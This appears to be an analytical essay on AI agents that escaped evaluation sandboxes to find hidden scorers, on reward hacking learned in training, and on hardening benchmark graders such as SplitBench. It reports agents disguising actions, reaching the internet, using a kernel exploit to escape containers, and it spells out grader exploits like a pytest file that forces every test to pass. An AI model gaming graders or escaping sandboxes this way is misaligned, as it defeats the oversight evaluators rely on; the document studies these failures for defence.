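Agents rarely had a clear idea of how Hugging Face would help. Some thought the scorer or the target programs might run on its systems, but those assigned to look for a link found none. Most recognised that the attack was outside their task, but agents only occasionally held back for that reason. A hidden scorer can therefore endanger unrelated organisations, because an agent that doesn't know where the scorer is may look in the wrong place.

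### Secrecy or weak isolation

One explanation of the incident is that the agents looked for the scorer because OpenAI had not told them exactly how it would score them. They had their flags by the first night, and on this view they would have stopped there if they had been sure of passing. Publishing the scoring method would not have made the grader any better, though. The agents would probably have submitted the calculated flags, and OpenAI would have recorded a large number of false passes.

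The secrecy was also only partial. The agents had a published description of a grader and could not tell that OpenAI was running a different one. Their mistaken belief that the published grader was in use may have discouraged the simple cheat. How well it did so is unknown, because METR did not closely investigate the agents' final submissions.

The other explanation is that the isolation was weak and the secrecy incidental. If so, agents stuck on a task should use any way out of a sandbox, whether or not the grader is hidden, and a hidden scorer should do little harm if the sandbox holds. Events before July support this. In May, during training, an agent working on a spreadsheet couldn't open the files linked in its task and tried to reach the internet through the same package service. Another agent left a note there asking for a missing database file, which was the first message on an earlier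 board. A third agent, looking for that file, searched Hugging Face with an exposed login token. None of these agents needed to find a grader, but they were already using the same service and website.

The agents that Han and colleagues tested also took answers that nobody had hidden. An agent that lacks an answer has a reason to look for it, even when the scoring is fully open.

Weak isolation and impossible tasks were probably enough to cause a break-out, but they don't explain why agents that could already produce the right flags spent several more days on the problem, or why information about the scorer became the main goal. Uncertainty about the scoring explains both. Nobody has tested this directly. A lab could do so by giving agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, telling half of them exactly how the environment scores their work, and counting the attempts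 to leave. The informed agents should make far fewer attempts if secrecy is the main motive, and about as many as the others if it is incidental.

Answers and scoring methods also need different remedies. If a scorer still works once agents know its design, the designer can publish that design, which removes the reason to search for it. Publishing the answers would make the test useless, so designers need to isolate them or replace them regularly. Isolation is hardly possible on BrowseComp, because the task is to search the web. Anthropic could only block pages that it knew were leaking answers, and other copies could appear at any time.

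### From evaluation back to training

The agents seem to have learned some of these habits in training. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found cheating that had earned reward. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its outputs with those of a hidden copy. It found a way to reach the copy, submitted the copy's code and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools couldn't do this, so it took control of the computer and changed the time directly.

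OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs. Most of the cheating was more ordinary, such as taking answers from public websites or version histories, as in General Reasoning's audit. OpenAI learned this afterwards by reviewing the agents' reasoning. It did not compare the model with one trained without those rewards, so the size of their effect is unknown. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated several companies' models and similarly found that training methods, and not just capability, substantially shape how models cheat.

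In an evaluation, an impossible task produces a zero, or a false pass if the agent cheats. Impossible tasks do more harm in training, because only attempts that score without solving the task can change the weights. If all 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks are impossible, 22 percent of the benchmark could only teach a policy to cheat.

Training would probably also have corrected the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would reject a calculated flag. In July they never found out that one would pass, because they thought submitting it would waste their only chance. In training, a few attempts that submitted one anyway would have earned full reward, and the behaviour would have become more common.

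The agents may have learned in this way not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. They went to great lengths to disguise their actions but did little to hide their reasoning, although a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen both. METR suggests that this may have come from training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning. METR also considers it possible that the agents got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of scorers.

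The rate of misconduct does not carry over as easily. OpenAI ran the July evaluations with its usual safeguards switched off. When it later tested agents with the instructions and software from its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. But those tests used a finished model, and prompts are a weaker remedy during training.

Repairing the environment does not undo what a model has learned in it. The agents that built the July message board ran on a model that had trained while an earlier board and a route to the internet were open. OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages and were back on the internet.

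## A grader built to be safe when its code is public

A designer can try to build a grader that stays reliable when the agent knows exactly how it works, instead of closing leaks one at a time, as OpenAI did with its package service. Few graders in use come close to meeting this standard.

### Full marks without solving a task

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any task.

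The SWE-bench exploit is nine lines long. Before running the tests, the benchmark restores the official test files but leaves any files the agent has added. The exploit adds a pytest configuration file that turns every result into a pass, which the models trained by Hu and colleagues also learned to do. On another benchmark, FrontierSWE, the scoring system reads the reward from a file in the sandbox that the agent can write in advance. Hiding the tests would not stop either exploit, because neither depends on what the tests check.

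A second agent then patched each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were still highly vulnerable. Three rounds of attack and repair on the four most improved benchmarks brought the share below 10 percent on all of them and to zero on two, though exploits that BenchJack did not find may remain.

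The four benchmarks already had features such as strong isolation of the agent and scoring by fixed rules. In the others, the agent's code ran alongside the grader, and Wang and colleagues argue that a patch cannot undo that choice. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Hao Wang, who led the work, says that many agent benchmarks skip the design stages that older software projects went through.

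### Running the code in one place and judging it in another

A grader usually has to run the agent's code, and that code can interfere with whatever runs beside it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives an example from KernelBench, where agents write fast GPU programs. The grader measures speed with an ordinary Python timing function. A submission can replace this function with one that always returns zero, and the grader then reports an infinite speedup.

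In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) propose SplitBench, a framework that separates running the tests from judging the results, so that an agent gains much less by taking over the test environment. In their example, the agent must extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, returns "ace". In the original benchmark, one test file contains the expression, the expected answer and the comparison, and it runs in an environment that the agent's code can control. SplitBench grades the same task in six steps.

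1. The agent edits the ABS interpreter in its own sandbox. It can try out expressions there, but those runs do not count.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the source files it changed. Running processes, edited test files and changes elsewhere on the machine stay behind.
3. SplitBench puts the copied files into a fresh copy of the original environment, with no network access, and builds the interpreter.
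4. A trusted program called the Oracle, which runs outside that environment and holds the expected answers, sends in a list of expressions without their answers.
5. A small program called the adapter runs each expression through the agent's interpreter and returns the type and value of each result, such as the string "ace".
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right format and size. The Oracle then compares each value with the expected one and decides whether the attempt passes.

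Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent's code has taken over everything in the fresh environment, including the adapter. Even then, the code can't forge a pass by reporting that the tests succeeded, because the Oracle checks only the values. The code can see the test inputs, but it can't send them anywhere, and SplitBench destroys the environment afterwards.

SplitBench also runs each group of tests in its own environment. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run both in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the right answer. SplitBench runs them in separate environments, so the Python code can't reach the compiled C program.

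### What has to stay secret

Only two things have to stay secret. One is the hidden data, meaning the expected answers and any unreleased test inputs. The other is a random seed that the operator picks for each run. The Oracle's code, the adapters and SplitBench itself can all be public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

By the test applied earlier to each part of a grader, the seed is a key and the expected answers are closer to a password that nobody changes. SplitBench uses the seed only for tasks whose original tests already drew random inputs, and the other tasks depend entirely on fixed answers.

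Houlamy and colleagues used two benchmarks whose tests were already public, so those answers were not secret either. To get the design's full protection, a lab would have to write tests and keep them unpublished.

### Moving existing tasks to the new design

The team tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, a set of long software projects, and succeeded with 180. One agent rewrote each task's grading, and a second looked for ways to break the result. The second agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67 of them. The agents' work cost a median of about $10 per task at public prices.

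To check that the converted tasks still graded fairly, the team had two other models attempt them and graded each attempt with both graders. The graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 attempts, or 98.7 percent. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader wrongly counted crashed tests as passed. In twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added broken ones, which the original grader then ran. The last involved a program that behaved differently from run to run.

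The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because they contained a type of file link that two of the conversions did not accept. If all seven count as disagreements, agreement falls to 98.2 percent.

The team also tested each conversion against attacks written for that task, 429 in all. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team included a conversion in the study only after it had rejected all its attacks. The original graders' result is more informative, since it shows how easily a determined agent could fool them.

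### How much hiding the grading code is worth

A separate attack study tested the finished conversions and estimated how much protection secrecy adds. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked each task twice, with instructions to get a passing verdict without solving it. In one attempt it had the task and a general description of SplitBench. In the other it could also read the task's grading code, including the Oracle's code, but not the hidden data.

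| | Grading code hidden | Grading code readable |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 (15.8%) | 42 (25.0%) |
| Through weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| With answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| By faking the implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

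Hiding the code lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points. The difference is about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

The groups also differ, because the model's own safeguards against harmful requests stopped 41 attempts when the code was hidden and 12 when it was readable. If every stopped attempt would have failed, the success rates over all 180 tasks would be 12 percent with hidden code and 23 percent with readable code. If every one would have succeeded, the rates would be 35 and 30 percent, and hiding the code would appear to have made things worse. That second case is far-fetched. If the stopped attempts with readable code had succeeded at the usual 25 percent, 56 percent of those with hidden code would have had to succeed to close the gap. Secrecy therefore probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

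Almost all the difference comes from weak tests, which accept work that does not solve the task. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the test checks only that the correct number appears somewhere in the file. An attacker who had read the test wrote a file containing every whole number below ten million. Another test, for a program that renders an image, uses a similarity measure that accepts a single-pixel image.

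Attackers exploited weak tests in 34 tasks. In 20 of them, the attack worked only when the attacker could read the grader's code. In 13 it worked whether or not the code was hidden, and in one it worked only when the code was hidden. Some of the 13 tasks have tests that are easy to guess from the task. For example, a task about cancelling concurrent jobs has a test that checks the printed lines, and the attacker printed them. Hiding the code delayed the discovery of some weaknesses and did nothing about others, while stricter tests would have stopped attackers with or without access to the code.

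The quality of the original tests mattered much more than secrecy. When the attacker could read the grader's code, weak tests let it through on 28 of the 68 Terminal-Bench tasks but only 5 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks.

The three faked implementations show a different problem. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, so that code can take over the adapter and return acceptable values without doing the work. In a networking task, the expected outcomes were results such as an error or a blocked call, which the attacker could work out from the task and the Oracle's code without the hidden data. An expected value such as "ace" is harder to produce without a working interpreter, but an answer with only two or three possible values gives little protection wherever the Oracle keeps it.

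One of the conversion errors put a secret into the public part. In a task about finding the best chess move, a comment in the Oracle's code stated the answer, and the attacker read it. Neither the agent that wrote the conversion nor the agent that reviewed it had noticed the comment.

### Repairing a grader by attacking it

Other groups keep the original form of grading and try to fix its flaws. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs the agent's code under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the reward. Its developers attacked their own graders during development and added a check after each successful attack.

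Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this cycle. Their method first moves the grader into a separate container and copies only the agent's output files into it. One model then tries to earn full marks dishonestly, with the grader's code in front of it, and another repairs whatever flaw it finds. Up to 15 rounds follow, for an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task. The repairs came from relatively weak models, and stronger ones attacked the result, with three attempts per task. The strongest attacker, Claude Opus 5, had these success rates:

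| State of the grader | Attacker can read the code? | Terminal-Bench | KernelBench | SETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 69.9% | 93.1% | 90.1% |
| Original | Yes | 99.3% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Separate container | No | 30.1% | 3.1% | 62.8% |
| Separate container | Yes | 96.1% | 92.5% | 95.1% |
| After all repairs | No | 12.1% | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| After all repairs | Yes | 63.1% | 81.1% | 74.2% |

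SETA is a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. On KernelBench, the repaired grader resisted all 159 attempts by an attacker who couldn't read its code, but an attacker who could read it succeeded in 129 of 159 attempts. A team that tested only with the first attacker would have concluded that the grader was secure.

Secrecy seems to help much more here than in SplitBench, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different attackers and tasks, and Houlamy and colleagues made only one attempt per task. Reading the grader's code would also be more useful here for two reasons. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the hardened graders still compute the verdict where the agent's code runs. An ordinary test file also usually contains the expected answers, so an attacker who reads it probably gets those as well as the grading rules, whereas SplitBench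 keeps the answers separate from the rules.

The separate container did little against attackers who could read the code. Houlamy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with *BenchShield* (2026), which traces the paths by which an agent can influence its own score. Running the grader in a separate environment closed most of the paths on four of the seven properties BenchShield checks, but some stayed open whenever the grader ran the agent's code.

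Zeng and colleagues also tested what happens when the model looking for flaws can't read the grader. When Opus 5 could read the code of the resulting graders, 91.2 percent of its attacks succeeded, compared with 63.1 percent against graders built with the full method. When it couldn't read the code, 25.8 percent succeeded, compared with 12.1 percent. Hiding a grader from the people or models that test it therefore makes it weaker, even if the eventual attacker never sees the code.

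Repairs can also make a grader reject honest work. In an image classification task, one repair passed all 11 known solutions but left a file out of the list to be copied, so a new honest solution that needed the file failed. The error was found because the method has a fresh model attempt the task after every repair. Without this check and the method's others, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2 to 71.2 percent.

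*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that simple hardening cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, without lowering task success. The starting rate was therefore only about 6.5 percent, far below the rates above for agents that were told to attack.

### What changes when the verdict becomes a reward

SplitBench reports its verdicts only to the operator, not to the agent. The attackers in the study by Houlamy and colleagues each had to commit to one attempt without seeing a result. In training, however, the verdict is the reward, so the policy learns from it.

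More attempts alone raise the chance of at least one success. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the repaired Terminal-Bench graders, succeeded in 40.2 percent of its attempts, but it succeeded at least once in three tries on 58.8 percent of the tasks. The model did not learn between those attempts, as it does in training. Suppose one rollout in 100 satisfies a weak test without solving the task. Over 96 rollouts, the most that an average task received in the run by Zarov and colleagues, the chance that at least one does so is 62 percent. If one does, training then makes that behaviour more common.

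In the token-counting task, the policy could start from a rollout that printed its working along with several candidate answers, then gradually learn to print longer lists of candidates. At least 34 of the 180 converted tasks (19 percent) had a weak test.

The measured advantage of hiding the code would therefore probably shrink during training, and the results for attackers who could read the code are the better guide for a designer. Nobody has measured whether the advantage shrinks. Houlamy and colleagues tested only finished models, and Zeng and colleagues leave using their method in reinforcement learning to future work.

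Separating running from judging should hold up better, except for answers with few possible values. The reward depends on the values the Oracle receives, however many rollouts try to forge a report. A training version could also draw fresh inputs, as the repaired compiler environments did.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* proposes an audit that a lab can use to look for weak tests before training starts. The lab could also repeat the repair cycle of Zeng and colleagues as the policy improves. Some repairs are simple. For example, the token-counting test could require the file to contain one number and nothing else.

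### Tasks and attacks outside the design

SplitBench can't grade every task. Most of the 22 tasks that weren't converted needed a running service or special privileges, or had to meet a speed target. Speed is hard to grade because the agent's code controls the environment where it would be measured.

The separation is also incomplete in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions. These projects come with regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that existing features still work. Converting them all would have taken a lot of work, so for these tests the Oracle accepts the pass or fail that the original test program reports. The agent's code can forge that report. It can't pass the task this way alone, because the Oracle still checks the new feature by value, but in training a policy could earn full reward for adding the feature even if it broke existing ones.

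The Oracle also judges only results. One of the faked implementations was supposed to add rolling-window statistics to a data library, but it passed the work to pandas, another library that already had them. A monitor could detect this in the transcript. Houlamy and colleagues advise against letting a monitor change the verdict automatically, since the agent writes its own transcript and could mislead the monitor.

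The evidence that SplitBench has no flaws comes mostly from one model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the conversions, reviewed them and attacked them, so it may have missed the same things each time. The instructions also told the attacker not to escape its container or attack the network controls, because the safeguards otherwise stopped it. The framework's designers reviewed that part of the code themselves.

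SplitBench's security depends on keeping the agent isolated from the Oracle. In July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and gain full control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker containers, which share the host's kernel, so the same exploit would give an agent access to the Oracle and its answers. Running each environment in its own small virtual machine would isolate it more strongly, and the framework could make that switch without changing its design.
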